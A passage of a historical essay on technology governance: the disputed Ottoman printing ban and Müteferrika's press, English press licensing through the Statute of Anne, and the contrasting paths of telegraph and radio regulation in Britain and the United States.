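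Schwartz traced the story from Thevet onwards. A French royal librarian cited the order of 1515 in the late eighteenth century, probably relying on Thevet. Nineteenth-century Ottoman historians found the tale of religious resistance useful because they wanted to limit religion's influence on public life. In the twentieth century Bernard Lewis, a leading historian of the Middle East, lent his authority to the story of the ban. Some had long doubted it. After one scholar mentioned the edict in a Turkish journal in 1911, another replied there five years later that the first could not have seen it, because the Ottoman archives hold no edicts from before 1553.

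But as Pearse (2009) argues in *Printing banned by Islam?*, the absence of an edict from 1485 proves little if the archives hold nothing that old. The case that there was no ban therefore has to rest on other evidence. Some good evidence comes from Luigi Marsigli, an Italian count who knew the Ottomans for twenty years and spoke their language. He wrote that the Turks did not print, but that the common belief in a prohibition was wrong.

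Marsigli is the best witness against a legal ban, but his next sentences are less helpful to Schwartz because he reports that somebody turned printers away. He wrote that the Turks did not want to deprive their many copyists of a living, and had said so to Christians and Jews who hoped to introduce printing for profit. Pierre Belon, a French traveller of the 1540s, wrote that the Jews of Istanbul were not permitted to print in Turkish or Arabic. There are also tales of officials throwing imported printing equipment into the sea, though Istanbul Tarihi's *The Printing Presses of Istanbul (1453-1839)* says they cannot be verified.

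Pearse concludes that there was a ban in practice, whatever its legal form. A few second-hand reports can't establish that, but they make it plausible that officials refused some individual requests.

### What people did print

Jewish refugees from Spain opened a press in Istanbul in 1493 with equipment from Naples. Their first book ends with a blessing on Sultan Bayezid, who had supposedly made printing a capital crime. According to Leber, Jewish printers in the empire published more than 460 titles in the sixteenth century, 280 of them in Istanbul. An Armenian press followed in 1567 and a Greek one in 1627. Jesuits had the Greek press shut down after a year. Arab Christians in Aleppo began printing religious books in Arabic script in 1706.

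İbrahim Müteferrika, a Transylvanian convert to Islam, founded the first Turkish press with an official named Said Efendi. Müteferrika wrote a tract on the benefits of printing and asked Sultan Ahmed III for permission. The empire's chief religious jurist ruled that printing was lawful if educated people checked the proofs, and Ahmed III appointed three judges and the head of a dervish lodge as proofreaders. His decree covered dictionaries and books on subjects such as history, medicine and astronomy. It excluded religious law, commentary on the Qur'an, the traditions of the Prophet and theology. According to the decree, Müteferrika had left these subjects out of his request. *The Müteferrika Press* (Sabev 2025) reports that historians still disagree about whether the state forbade him to print religious books or he never meant to.

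The press brought out its first book, a dictionary, in 1729, and had published 16 or 17 works by 1742. Ayalon's *The Arabic Print Revolution* counts 24 books and about 13,000 copies from Istanbul's Turkish presses between 1727 and 1800, an average of fewer than 200 copies a year. European printers had already produced at least 15 million copies by 1500.

Müteferrika's successors lost money. New owners revived the press in the 1780s, failed to sell their first three titles, and agreed to print more only if the state paid. From 1802 the government let its own press, in the Üsküdar district, publish some religious works, but five years later the manager reported that the books could not be sold. A later manager died in 1821 owing 99,106 kuruş, about four times the capital the state had put into the business.

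Six new presses opened in the ten years after 1831 and published 278 books, and thirteen more opened in the decade after that. Schwartz's *Meaningful Mediums* dates Cairo's government printing industry from the 1820s and its private presses from the 1850s.

### A ruler's reasons to keep printing out

*The Political Economy of Mass Printing*, by the economists Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin (2010), gives the most developed political explanation for the delay. It acknowledges that the edict of 1485 may not be genuine, but infers that some severe restriction existed. Its main textual evidence is a line in the 1727 decree which promises that printing will be "unveiled like a bride and will not again be hidden".

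In their model, a ruler takes a share of what his subjects produce, and he can take more when they consider him legitimate. Ottoman sultans got much of their legitimacy from religious scholars, who preached the Friday sermon in the sultan's name and gave opinions on which taxes were lawful. The scholars' authority rested on teaching in person, with each student reading a text aloud until the master was satisfied. If people could learn from cheap books, the scholars would lose influence and the sultan would find taxes harder to collect. Printing could therefore reduce the sultan's income even if it made the country richer.

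Coşgel and colleagues use θ for how fully people may exploit the new technology, from 1 (a complete ban) to a maximum of θ*. Output is proportional to θ. The share the ruler can collect is proportional to e^(γθ), where γ is negative if the technology damages his legitimacy. His revenue is therefore proportional to θe^(γθ), which peaks at θ = −1/γ when γ is negative.

Suppose that free printing would double output, so that θ* = 2. The ruler's best policy depends on how much damage printing does:

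| Damage to legitimacy (γ) | Best policy for the ruler | Revenue under that policy, compared with a ban | Revenue under free printing, compared with a ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | free printing | +48% | +48% |
| −0.8 | restricted printing (θ = 1.25) | +2% | −10% |
| −1.2 | a ban | 0 | −40% |

The model also explains some things that Muslim conservatism in general cannot. The Ottomans adopted firearms within decades of first encountering them, and guns increased the sultan's revenue and helped his soldiers collect it. By 1450 European rulers depended less on the Church, which had already lost much of book production to the universities. By the eighteenth century the sultans were relying more on provincial notables, and the religious hierarchy had become a closed elite with less influence over ordinary people, so the sultans had less to lose by allowing a press.

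However, nobody has measured γ, and the model can produce any of the three policies depending on the value chosen. It shows that a ban could have been rational, but we need other evidence that there was one. The decree of 1588 is also hard to reconcile with the model. If Murad III feared what people might learn from books without a teacher, he should have worried about imported Arabic books, but he protected the men who sold them. Perhaps too few of these books were imported to matter.

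The religious scholars seem to have suffered little from the press once it existed. Başaran (2023), in *Reconsidering the Role of Ulema and Scribal Actors in the Ottoman Transition*, finds that they checked its texts, directed it and used it to advance their careers. Two former chief judges took over Müteferrika's press after his death. This evidence covers the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and the scholars of 1500 may have felt differently. Opinion was divided even in the 1720s. Ayalon cites Guy Burak's finding that some senior scholars objected to Müteferrika's plan.

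### Few buyers, many copyists and a difficult script

The simplest rival explanation is that hardly anyone wanted to buy printed books. Leber asks what an official Ottoman press would have printed in the sixteenth century. Jewish, Armenian and Greek readers mostly bought religious books. If Muslims preferred to keep sacred texts in manuscript, a printer would have been left with subjects like geography and medicine, which interested only a small elite who could get such books from abroad. Historians usually put Ottoman literacy at 2 to 3 percent as late as 1800, against 10 to 30 percent in sixteenth-century western Europe.

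Coşgel and colleagues reply that low literacy did not stop Europeans from buying huge numbers of bibles, and that literacy may have stayed low because there was no printing. The best evidence for weak demand is the unsold stock of the Istanbul presses. But that stock dates from 1780 to 1820 and belonged to businesses that sold mainly secular books, so we cannot infer from it how a printed Qur'an would have sold in 1500.

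Political pressure from copyists is a weaker explanation. Ayalon calls Marsigli's figure of 80,000 or more copyists in Istanbul, which historians often repeat, "patently implausible" because it would make about one in three of the city's working men a copyist. There is little sign that the copyists had a guild, and even in Paris, where scribes did have one, they delayed printing by only twenty years. Still, a good supply of manuscripts could have discouraged printers by leaving them fewer customers.

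The script made printing harder too. Arabic letters join up and change shape according to their position, so a typesetter needs many more pieces of type than for Latin script. Readers used to fine calligraphy also found the early typefaces ugly. Lithography removed both difficulties because it prints from writing or drawing on a flat stone, so a printer can reproduce a calligrapher's page without setting type. The technique was invented in Germany in the 1790s and reached Istanbul in 1831. After 1850, more than thirty lithographic presses opened in the city.

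Lithography cannot be the whole explanation, although the timing fits well. Europeans had printed with Arabic type since the early 1500s, and a Jewish foundry in Istanbul helped Müteferrika make his. The state press, which used type, published 117 works between 1824 and 1840, so growth had begun before lithography could have had much effect. Much of the new demand came from the government, which needed army manuals, schoolbooks and an official newspaper.

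### If no sultan banned printing

Without an edict, the political model has less to explain, but it can still explain why officials might have refused the people who asked to print, and why no sultan before Ahmed III sponsored a press. It fits 1727 better than 1485, since a ruler who permits dictionaries but excludes theology is following the middle policy in the table. Müteferrika may have proposed that compromise himself because he expected a broader request to fail.

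Historians would need records of requests and refusals to apply the model to the two centuries before him, and they have almost none. Ayalon knows of only two Ottoman authors who discussed printing before the eighteenth century. One noted its technical advantages, but neither openly recommended it. This silence could mean that few Muslims wanted a press, or that people kept quiet because they knew the authorities disliked printing.

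A ban, a series of quiet refusals or a general lack of interest could each explain the gap before 1727, so the gap isn't evidence for any one of them over the others. Schwartz rejects the question of why the Ottomans were late because it treats Europe's path as the normal one. Ayalon defends the comparison, provided that historians stay alert to that bias. Anyone who cites the Ottoman Empire as proof that early steering works has to point to a decision, and the only well-documented decisions sultans made about printing in Arabic script were to protect imports and license a press.

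The late start also had less lasting effects than people usually assume, since printing grew quickly once the state wanted printed matter and the technology suited the Arabic script.

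## England's printing monopoly, the end of licensing and the first copyright law

England kept far better records of its decisions about printing than the Ottoman Empire did. William Caxton opened the country's first press in 1476, and for more than two centuries the Crown, Parliament and the book trade fought over who could print and who had to approve what was printed. Parliament let book licensing lapse in 1695 and passed the first copyright law in 1710.

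### The bargain of 1557

London's stationers, who copied, decorated, bound and sold books, formed a guild in 1403, before anyone in Europe printed with movable type. They asked Henry VIII for a royal charter in 1542 without success, but Mary I granted them one in 1557. From then on, only members of the Stationers' Company and people with a royal patent could print anything for sale in England. A member who wanted to publish a book got the wardens' approval and entered the title in the company's register, and no other member could then print it. Historians call this right stationers' copyright. It never expired, and authors could not hold it because they did not belong to the company.

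Historians disagree about why Mary gave the company its monopoly. The usual account is that she did so in return for the company policing the press, and the charter's preamble supports this by presenting the charter as a remedy for seditious and heretical books. But Deazley (2008), in *Commentary on the Stationers' Royal Charter 1557*, leans towards historians who see an ordinary grant of privileges to a trade that had asked for them. A year after the charter, Mary still had to issue a proclamation against heretical books, including some printed secretly in England. When the Protestant Elizabeth I confirmed the charter in 1559, she even kept its words about defending Catholic doctrine, so she can hardly have seen it as a working plan for censorship.

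The bargain took shape over the next few decades. Deazley's *Commentary on Star Chamber Decree 1566* (2008) describes the decree as the first time the Crown openly linked the company's property with control over what people printed. Only 3 percent of entries in the company's register recorded Church approval in the 1560s, but 42 percent did by the 1580s. The company knew the London trade and could search printing shops for the Crown, which in return helped it against anyone who copied its members' books.

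### Licensing before publication

In 1637 the Star Chamber, a royal court that sat without a jury, turned these practices into a full system. Every book now needed an official licence before printing and an entry in the company's register. The court allowed only twenty master printers and fixed how many presses, journeymen and apprentices each could have.

The system lasted only four years. Parliament abolished the Star Chamber in 1641, during its quarrel with Charles I, and licensing collapsed. In April 1643 the Stationers petitioned Parliament to bring it back (discussed in Deazley's *Commentary on the Humble Remonstrance of the Company of Stationers 1643*, 2008), and in June Parliament restored licensing and registration by its own ordinance.

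John Milton attacked the ordinance in *Areopagitica* (1644), arguing that God had given people reason so that they could judge books for themselves, and that licensers would suppress useful works along with harmful ones. He proposed that books instead carry the name of the printer or author, so that courts could punish the guilty after publication. *Liberating the Press* (Kazan, 2023) finds that most of the later arguments against licensing were already in Milton's pamphlet. His arguments had little effect on Parliament for fifty years, and Milton later worked as a licenser.

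After the monarchy returned in 1660, the Licensing Act of 1662 put the rules of 1637 into a statute. An author or bookseller first had to take the manuscript to the licenser for its subject. Senior judges read law books, the secretaries of state read history and politics, and the Archbishop of Canterbury or the Bishop of London, or someone they appointed, read nearly everything else. The bookseller then entered the title in the Stationers' register. Only a limited number of master printers could print it, and only in London, York, Oxford or Cambridge. Imported books normally had to enter through the port of London, where customs officers could not open the packages until a Stationer and a scholar chosen by the bishops arrived.

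Most printers ignored the licensers. The bibliographer D. F. McKenzie examined 458 items from 1668 and found a licence on 52. Licensers received no salary, and one, Edmund Bohun, complained that he had to read six or eight hours a day to keep up. Kazan concludes that the government never meant to license everything. A missing licence gave the government an easy charge to bring against books it disliked for other reasons.

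The company also policed the press poorly, because its own members made money from forbidden books. Roger L'Estrange, whom the government put in charge of watching the press, pointed out in 1663 that the authorities had not fined a single bookseller despite the many seditious pamphlets in circulation. In the same year the printers asked the king to let them leave the company and form their own. They hinted that if they had a monopoly, they would no longer need to print treasonous works to make a living.

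### How the Act lapsed in 1695

Parliament had passed the Act for only two years and had to keep renewing it. It lapsed in 1679, during a crisis over the succession to the throne, and Parliament revived it in 1685. Parliament renewed it in 1693, although eleven members of the House of Lords protested that it left learning at the mercy of a "mercenary, and perhaps ignorant Licenser".

In December 1694 the philosopher John Locke circulated a memorandum against the Act among friends in Parliament. He wrote that some of the Act's terms were so broad that whoever ran the Church or the state could ban anything, perhaps even the claim that the Earth moves. He argued that people should be free to print whatever they could lawfully say, and should answer for it in court if they broke the law. Much of the memorandum attacked the Stationers, whom Locke called "lazy" and "ignorant". He complained that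 their monopoly made books more expensive than in the Netherlands, where the trade was free. The Dutch comparison matters for the early-choice claim because it shows that an alternative to the monopoly already existed nearby.

That winter the Commons drew up a bill to continue various expiring laws and left the Licensing Act out. The Lords put it back in. On 17 April 1695 the Commons refused to accept the change and gave eighteen reasons, which British History Online's *House of Commons Journal Volume 11* reproduces. Most of them concern trade:

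- The company held the sole right to print most of the classical authors. Scholars had to pay "extravagant" prices for its inaccurate editions and could not import better ones.
- Importers could lose their money, or their books could rot, while customs officers waited for the company or the bishops to send someone.
- A blacksmith had to tell the company before making ironwork for a press, or pay a £5 fine, even if the customer had not said what the iron was for.

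The Commons' first reason for opposing the Act was that it was ineffective, since it set no penalty for seditious books beyond what the ordinary law already provided. Other reasons concerned the power it gave the government. The king or a secretary of state could have any house searched, by day or night, if a messenger suspected that it contained unlicensed books. The Act also banned "offensive" books without defining the word, and the Commons noted that the Catholic James II might have used this ban against Protestant writers.

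The Lords gave way within two days, and the Act expired on 3 May. Because the Act had an expiry date, its opponents needed only the Commons to stop its renewal. Repealing a permanent law would have required a majority in both Houses and the king's consent. An end date keeps a law easy to correct, which is the quality Collingridge looked for in technologies.

### Whether principle played a part

The Victorian historian Thomas Macaulay thought that the Commons had freed the press almost by accident. "They knew not what they were doing", he wrote, and "not a word is said" about whether unlicensed printing was good for society. Many later historians agreed. Free Speech History's *1695* similarly describes Locke as attacking monopoly, high prices and searches rather than arguing for a free press.

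Robertson (2020), in *Habermas and the English Public Sphere Reconsidered*, disputes this. Locke's memorandum contained a general argument against censorship before publication, and several of the Commons' reasons follow the memorandum closely, including those on the word "offensive", the searches and the price of the classics. Locke's friend Edward Clarke presented the list of reasons to the House. Other writers had argued openly for a free press in the years before. In 1693, for example, Charles Blount published an adaptation of *Areopagitica*, and Locke knew the pamphlet. In January 1694 a member of Parliament told Bohun that one side of the House opposed any restraint of the press.

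Macaulay described the list accurately, except that the complaint about "offensive" books comes close to an argument from principle. The Commons wrote the list to persuade the Lords, who wanted to keep the Act, so even members who believed in a free press had good reason to talk about customs delays and blacksmiths rather than principle. The list is therefore weak evidence of the Commons' motives.

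Robertson's best evidence comes from the years after 1695. Churchmen and ministers tried repeatedly to bring back controls on the press. When the Commons rejected a press bill in 1699, one member, William Cowper, explained that letting anyone decide what was fit to publish was "contrary to the Liberty of a free people". Another bill failed in 1712. Some Tories also came to see that licensing would help only the party in power, which would not always be theirs. Parliament could have restored press licensing, since in 1737 it required plays to have a licence, a rule that lasted until 1968. Even if licensing lapsed partly by accident in 1695, later choices kept it from returning.

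Kazan argues that economic and political change explains why arguments that had failed since Milton's time now succeeded. People had become more hostile to monopolies granted by the Crown, and new institutions of public credit, such as the Bank of England, depended on investors who could get reliable news. The first explanation fits the Commons' complaints well, but the second is harder to believe because the Bank opened in 1694, only a year after Parliament had renewed the Act and a year before it let the Act lapse.

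### What changed after 1695

The trade expanded quickly. According to Kazan, London had about 50 presses in 1695 and 150 ten years later. A printer was at work in Bristol within a month of the Act's expiry. The official *London Gazette* had been the only newspaper, but three competitors were in wide circulation by the end of 1695.

Robertson measures the change with the English Short Title Catalogue, a database of early printed works. It lists an average of 1,749 titles a year for 1691–94, just before licensing lapsed, up from around 1,400 in each of the years Robertson samples from the 1670s and 1680s. The count reached 3,001 in 1715, then fell to 2,112 in 1718, after Parliament had made elections less frequent and the government had cracked down on the opposition press. The 1718 count was still about a fifth higher than the 1691–94 average.

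Robertson also gives totals for each half-century:

| Titles printed in | 1651–1700 | 1701–1750 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| England | 71,385 | 88,450 | +24% |
| Scotland | 3,373 | 11,574 | +243% |
| Ireland | 1,743 | 9,205 | +428% |
| All countries in the catalogue | 80,395 | 116,409 | +45% |

More than half of the growth came from outside England. Scotland and Ireland had their own systems of press control, so the end of English licensing can explain their growth only indirectly. Robertson's estimate that books per person in the British Isles rose from 4.3 to 6.9 depends on the assumption that print runs grew from 500 to 600 copies. If print runs had stayed at 500, the second figure would be 5.7.

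Other features of the data make the effect look smaller than it was. Licensing was not in force for several years of the first half-century, including the last five, which raises the starting figure. The catalogue also counts a newspaper as one title however many issues it published, and the change was greatest in newspapers. By 1704 they were selling about 44,000 copies a week.

The press was still not free in the modern sense. The government prosecuted authors and printers for seditious libel, and Parliament passed a blasphemy law in 1698 and taxed newspapers and pamphlets from 1712. In 1720 the authorities executed John Matthews, a nineteen-year-old apprentice, for printing a pamphlet supporting the exiled Stuarts. But officials could now act only after publication, usually before a jury. They also lost some of their power to search. In May 1695 the government's lawyers advised that officials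 could no longer look for presses under a general warrant and needed sworn information about a particular case.

### The Statute of Anne

The lapse also ended the legal backing for the Stationers' register. A bookseller who had paid for a work could no longer rely on the Act to stop a rival from reprinting it. Cheap reprints were good for readers, and Robertson cites evidence that the real price of books around 1700 was the lowest since printing began. The leading London booksellers, however, wanted protection again.

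The Stationers' Company first asked Parliament to restore licensing. When that failed, it petitioned for a law that dealt only with property, arguing that piracy ruined authors and their families and discouraged learning. The change was shrewd, since two of Locke's correspondents had observed in 1695 that "property" was a popular word and "licenser" was not. In 1710 Parliament passed an Act for the Encouragement of Learning, now known as the Statute of Anne after the reigning queen.

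The statute gave the author of a new book, or whoever bought the rights from the author, the sole right to print it for 14 years. If the author was still alive at the end, the right returned to the author for another 14 years. Books already in print got a single term of 21 years. Owners still had to enter the title in the Stationers' register to claim the penalties against pirates, but they no longer had to belong to the company or get a licence.

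The law the booksellers had sought gave them less than they had before, when they were used to owning books for ever. In practice most authors sold their rights to a bookseller, so the old firms did well for a long time. After the first terms ran out in 1731, the firms argued in court that an older, perpetual right lay behind the statute. The Court of King's Bench agreed in 1769, but the House of Lords rejected the idea in 1774. The statute's limits had taken 64 years to become fully effective, and many new editions followed.

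In 1790 the United States adopted the same terms of 14 years plus another 14. Later laws have made the terms much longer, but copyright is still based on authors' rights for a limited time, including in current disputes over AI.

### Whether the machine made texts reliable

The Stationers' rules are central to a dispute about what printing itself changed. Elizabeth Eisenstein argued in *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979) that the press gave Europe fixed texts. Scribes introduced new errors each time they copied a book, but a printer could make hundreds of nearly identical copies. Scholars in different cities could therefore study the same table or map and report mistakes for correction in the next edition. This allowed knowledge to build up from one generation to the next.

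Adrian Johns replied in *The Nature of the Book* (1998) that early printed books were not reliable in this way. Printers corrected pages mid-run and bound the old sheets with the new, so copies of the same edition differed. Pirates sold altered versions under the author's name. In 1712 Isaac Newton and Edmond Halley published the star catalogue of John Flamsteed, the Astronomer Royal, against his wishes, and Flamsteed later burned most of the copies. Johns argued that readers learned to trust print because people worked to make it trustworthy, through the register, the company's searches and its court for disputes, and by judging books by their sellers' reputations.

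The Commons' complaint about the classics supports Johns on one point. Printers abroad used the same kind of press as the Stationers and produced more accurate editions, so the machine alone did not guarantee a good text. But it also counts against too much faith in the company, whose monopoly protected the bad editions. (The complaint came from the company's opponents, who may have exaggerated.)

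Eisenstein and Johns can both be right, because Eisenstein was comparing printed books with manuscripts and Johns was comparing them with what modern readers expect. The press made uniform copies cheap under any set of rules, but readers' ability to tell a genuine edition from a pirated one depended on institutions, which people kept changing long after the press was new.

### Late decisions and their lessons

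Parliament ended licensing almost 250 years after Gutenberg set up his workshop in Mainz, and created copyright about 15 years later. Copyright and freedom from licensing have been among the most lasting institutions of print. Ending licensing reversed an arrangement that had stood, with interruptions, for well over a century and was well entrenched, since the Stationers' Company had rich members and a register full of perpetual rights. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that choices about a technology matter less as it gets older.

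Licensing ended late in the history of books, but newspapers were still young in 1695, so a defender of the early-choice claim could fairly call it an early decision for them. But if every new use of an old technology brings a new early period, people who miss the first one will get other chances. England had earlier chances to end licensing when controls collapsed in 1641 and 1679, but each time the controls returned within six years.

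Cinar (2025), in *Understanding technology regulation through history*, draws wider lessons from England's printing rules between the 1470s and 1710. Rulers supported the press at first, then restricted it when it threatened them. The groups that influenced the rules had money and a direct stake in printing, and money mattered most. Once the Crown and the Stationers were allies, only political upheavals from outside the trade broke their hold. Cinar concludes that the best way to prevent monopoly and censorship is to bring many different interests into regulation so that they check each other. In McGill University's *What the history of the printing press can teach us about AI* (2025), Cinar applies this to AI and compares today's technology companies with the powerful printers of the past.

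The Stationers' petition of 1643 and the booksellers' campaign before 1710 fit the finding about money and a direct stake. Locke fits it less well because, although he had a stake in the trade as an author, his memorandum's influence came more from friends in Parliament than from wealth. The advice to include many interests has weaker support, because England had a narrow alliance for most of the period and offers little evidence of how a broad one would have worked. Cinar relies mainly on other historians' work and presents the case as a way to notice recurring patterns, without claiming that it shows what today's regulators should do.

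Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, draws nearly the opposite lesson from press licensing. Dickinson argues that people greet a new technology with wonder, then become afraid and pass special laws, which protect established firms and soon go out of date. In Dickinson's view, general laws against fraud, injury and other wrongs would usually work better. The Licensing Act is a good example of the danger, and after 1695 England controlled what people printed mainly through general laws on libel and treason. But those laws could be brutal, as Matthews's execution shows, and the Statute of Anne, although a special law for print, opened ownership to people outside the company.

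## The telegraph and radio in the United States and Britain

The telegraph and radio allow a closer comparison than the printing press, because England, Spain and Venice differed in religion, wealth and form of government as well as in their rules for printing. Britain and the United States shared a language, related legal traditions and much the same equipment, yet by the 1930s public bodies ran both services in Britain and private companies ran them in the United States. The telegraph had started out private in Britain and public in the United States.

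### Congress declines to buy the telegraph

In 1837 the US Treasury asked for advice on a national telegraph system. Seventeen of the eighteen people who replied had in mind a visual one, which passes signals along by sight. The other was Samuel Morse, a painter and professor who proposed sending pulses of electricity along a wire. In 1843 Congress gave Morse $30,000 for a 40-mile trial line between Washington and Baltimore. It opened in May 1844, and the next year the Post Office took it over and charged the public to use it.

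Morse wanted the government to buy his telegraph patent and build a national network. According to Invention & Technology's *The Selling of Samuel Morse*, the patent commissioner, several influential newspapers and Henry Clay, a presidential candidate in 1844, supported a purchase. But Congress twice refused to pay for an extension to New York, in June 1844 and February 1845. Nobody had expected the first line, between Washington and Baltimore, to cover its costs, because the cities were close together and already had excellent mail.

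A public telegraph was clearly a realistic alternative, since the Post Office was running one. But Congress's refusal to buy Morse's patent doesn't show that it preferred private enterprise on principle. Nonnenmacher's *History of the U.S. Telegraph Industry* reports that Morse also failed to sell the patent to several groups of businessmen.

Morse's manager then sold the rights route by route. By 1851 there were 75 companies with 21,147 miles of wire. Four firms competed between New York and Buffalo, and rates there fell by more than half. But a message from Boston to St. Louis could pass over the lines of five companies, and if it arrived garbled or went missing, none of them took responsibility. Mergers reduced this problem but let the surviving companies charge more. In 1866 Western Union absorbed its last two big rivals, which left it with over 90 percent of the market.

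### Britain buys out its companies

Private companies started the telegraph in Britain. In 1845 investors paid £115,000 for a major stake in the telegraph of William Cooke and Charles Wheatstone, who had installed it on several railways before Morse's line opened. Morse could not have raised that much in the United States, where venture capital was scarce. The supply of capital therefore explains how the telegraph began in each country at least as well as political principles do.

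By the 1860s British merchants and newspapers were complaining that the telegraph companies charged too much, worked slowly and left many towns without service. One company had planned to charge a uniform shilling for twenty words, modelled on the penny post, but BT's *Private Telegraph Companies* notes that the company did not start work until 1860, when its rivals were already well established. In 1868 Parliament authorised the Post Office to buy the telegraphs, and in early 1870 the Post Office took over about 30 companies, by the count in Grace's Guide.

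Nationalisation reversed Britain's first choice after about 25 years, when the network already covered much of the country. The wires, offices and operators stayed in place under a new owner, so the government needed only the political will and the money to buy the network.

### Prices, use and control of news

The Post Office charged a shilling, about 24 American cents in gold, to send twenty words anywhere in the country. Western Union's average charge in 1867 was $1.09. Comparing the two figures exaggerates the difference, because American messages travelled much further and the paper dollar was then worth less than a gold one. Some British customers paid more than before, since short messages within a town had cost sixpence, or half a shilling.

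In their last years, the private British companies carried fewer than 7 million messages a year, or less than 0.23 per inhabitant. Western Union carried about 0.24 per American in 1870, so use was almost equal in the two countries. By 1872 the Post Office was carrying 15 million a year, about 0.47 per person, according to *90,000,000 Telegrams*, a newspaper article for the jubilee of state ownership. Nationalisation doesn't explain all of this growth, because Western Union's traffic also rose by more than half between 1867 and 1870.

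Western Union's average price fell to 30 cents by 1900, but 30 to 40 percent of its revenue was profit, so it could have charged about 20 cents and still covered its costs. Hochfelder (2000), in *A Comparison of the Postal Telegraph Movement in Great Britain and the United States*, concludes that the British telegraph service was cheap and accessible but soon ran a large deficit and held back the telephone.

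Control of the wires also gave Western Union power over news. It was a partner of the Associated Press, a news agency that a few newspapers controlled. According to *In the Beginning*, Newswatch's review of Starr's history of the media, the agency's head, William Henry Smith, used its reports to support the Republican, Rutherford Hayes, in the presidential election of 1876. In the review's account, Western Union also broke its own confidentiality rules and told Smith what was in the Democrats' telegrams while a special commission was settling disputed electoral votes. Starr told WNYC Studios that the monopoly helped to throw the election one way. Hayes won by a single electoral vote, so many things could have tipped the result, but sharing the telegrams was a serious abuse whether or not it changed the outcome.

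British newspapers had their own dispute with the private telegraph companies and were among the strongest supporters of nationalisation. Once it took over the telegraphs, the Post Office carried their news at a loss, so taxpayers in effect subsidised the press.

American reformers tried to follow the British example. Between 1866 and 1890 they introduced more than seventy bills in Congress for a government telegraph, and Western Union's lobbyists helped defeat them all. Hochfelder finds that the campaign still pushed Western Union to improve its service. Congress did not make the telegraph companies common carriers, which must accept messages from any paying customer, until 1910. The strength of a single dominant owner is a more plausible explanation for why Britain changed course and the United States did not than the age of the networks, which was about the same in both countries. Two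 cases are too few to prove it.

Princeton CITP draws another lesson from Starr, that American policy at its best kept the owners of one technology from controlling the next. Western Union's failure to control the telephone is a poor example, because its managers turned down Alexander Graham Bell's telephone patent when he offered it for $100,000. AT&T, the telephone company that grew out of Bell's patent, is a better example. It gained control of Western Union in 1909 and gave it up in 1913 under pressure from the Justice Department.

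### Why somebody had to allocate radio frequencies

Each radio station transmits on one frequency, and listeners tune their sets to it. If two stations within range use the same frequency, listeners hear both at once. If the frequencies differ slightly, the waves combine to produce a whistle. Stations at 1,000 and 1,001 kilohertz, for example, produce a tone of 1 kilohertz. After dark the upper atmosphere reflects these waves back to earth, so a powerful station can spoil reception hundreds of miles away.

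American broadcasters in the late 1920s had only 90 channels for about 700 stations. That shortage would have required rationing under any political system, but it did not determine whether the channels should go to companies, colleges or a state broadcaster.

### How American radio became commercial

Congress passed the Radio Act of 1912 eight years before regular broadcasting began. The act put the Secretary of Commerce and Labor in charge of licences but gave the secretary no authority to revoke them or to set a station's hours and transmitting power. Herbert Hoover, the secretary for most of the 1920s, assigned frequencies under an improvised system until a federal judge ruled against it in 1926. About 200 new stations then went on the air, total transmitting power rose by 75 percent, and few stations kept to their own frequencies.

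Most people did not yet think of broadcasting as a business. In 1925 non-profit groups, mostly colleges and universities, ran more than 200 stations, about two-fifths of the total (McChesney 1991, *An Almost Incredible Absurdity for a Democracy*). Companies ran stations mainly for publicity. Hoover said in 1924 that direct advertising would be "the quickest way to kill broadcasting" (quoted in *Studies in the Control of Radio*).

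Congress passed the Radio Act of 1927 as an emergency measure, with almost no discussion of what kind of broadcasting it wanted. The Act set up a Federal Radio Commission for one year and told it to favour stations that served the "public interest, convenience, or necessity". The commission soon noted that it could not end the interference between stations without removing at least 400 of them. But it had no budget and feared lawsuits, so at first it mostly moved stations to less crowded frequencies. In March 1928 Congress renewed the commission's mandate and added the Davis Amendment, which required equal service for every region of the country.

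That August the commission issued General Order 40, the decision that shaped American radio. Three commissioners with close ties to the industry had worked it out in unpublicised meetings with commercial broadcasters and engineers. It set aside 40 of the 90 channels for high-powered stations, each with a channel to itself, and made about 600 other stations share the remaining 50. Licences lasted three months, after which anyone could challenge a station for its frequency. The commission usually divided the broadcasting hours between the rivals, giving most of the time to the one it thought more worthy.

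| | Before the reallocation | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of stations in the NBC and CBS networks | 6.4% (1927) | 30% (1931) |
| Non-profit stations | about 200 (1927) | 65 (1934) |
| College and university stations | 95 (1927) | fewer than 50 (1930) |
| Yearly spending on radio advertising | very little nationally (before 1928) | $72 million (1934) |

The change was even larger than these numbers show. By 1931, the two networks accounted for nearly 70 percent of American broadcasting, measured by hours and transmitting power. By 1934, non-profit stations had only 2 percent of broadcast time.

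The commission argued that there were too few channels to give every religious, educational or labour group its own. It said a commercial station would broadcast whatever the public wanted, whereas a "propaganda" station (a term not meant as an insult) would promote its owner's views. WLWL, a New York station owned by the Paulist Fathers, a Catholic order, shows how this reasoning worked in practice. According to *The Rise & Fall of Broadcast Reform*, Campbell's review of McChesney's book on the subject, WLWL had to share its frequency with a commercial station in Atlantic City. By 1929 the commercial station had 110 hours a week and WLWL fewer than 16, none of them in the evening.

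Favouritism may be only part of the explanation. *The Davis Amendment and The Federal Radio Act of 1927* suggests that the commission rushed out a technical plan to satisfy Congress, and that perhaps only commercial stations could afford the equipment it required, though historians have not settled the question. College stations were also declining before the reallocation, from 128 in 1925 to 95 in 1927.

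### The organised opposition

McChesney shows that many Americans fought this outcome. Nine educational organisations formed a committee in 1930 with a $200,000 grant. Labour unions, the Paulists, the American Civil Liberties Union and newspapers that feared losing business also opposed the commercial system. One bill would have reserved 15 percent of channels for non-profit stations. In 1934 Senators Robert Wagner and Henry Hatfield proposed an amendment to reserve 25 percent, but the Senate rejected it 42 to 23. Congress then passed the Communications Act of 1934, which made regulation permanent under a new Federal Communications Commission.

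The networks divided their opponents before the vote. NBC gave the Chicago labour station WCFL exclusive rights to its frequency, and the station's director stopped lobbying. CBS offered the Paulists more hours if they would drop the amendment, but they refused. Politicians also depended on the networks for free airtime. Campbell adds that most reformers looked down on popular programmes, which made it hard for them to win over listeners.

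*Freedom of the Press for Whom?* (McChesney, 2007) attributes the reformers' defeat mainly to a corrupt process rather than to any public preference for commercial radio.

McChesney also co-founded a group that campaigns for media reform, so he has a stake in showing that the fight could have been won. But the industry's own words support part of his case. The broadcasters' chief lobbyist told them in 1931 that their system was "in very serious danger", and *Business Week* warned the next year of a "revolt of listeners" against advertising. However, listeners who disliked advertisements were not necessarily willing to pay for radio without them, and Starr stresses that Americans did not want a British-style tax on receivers.

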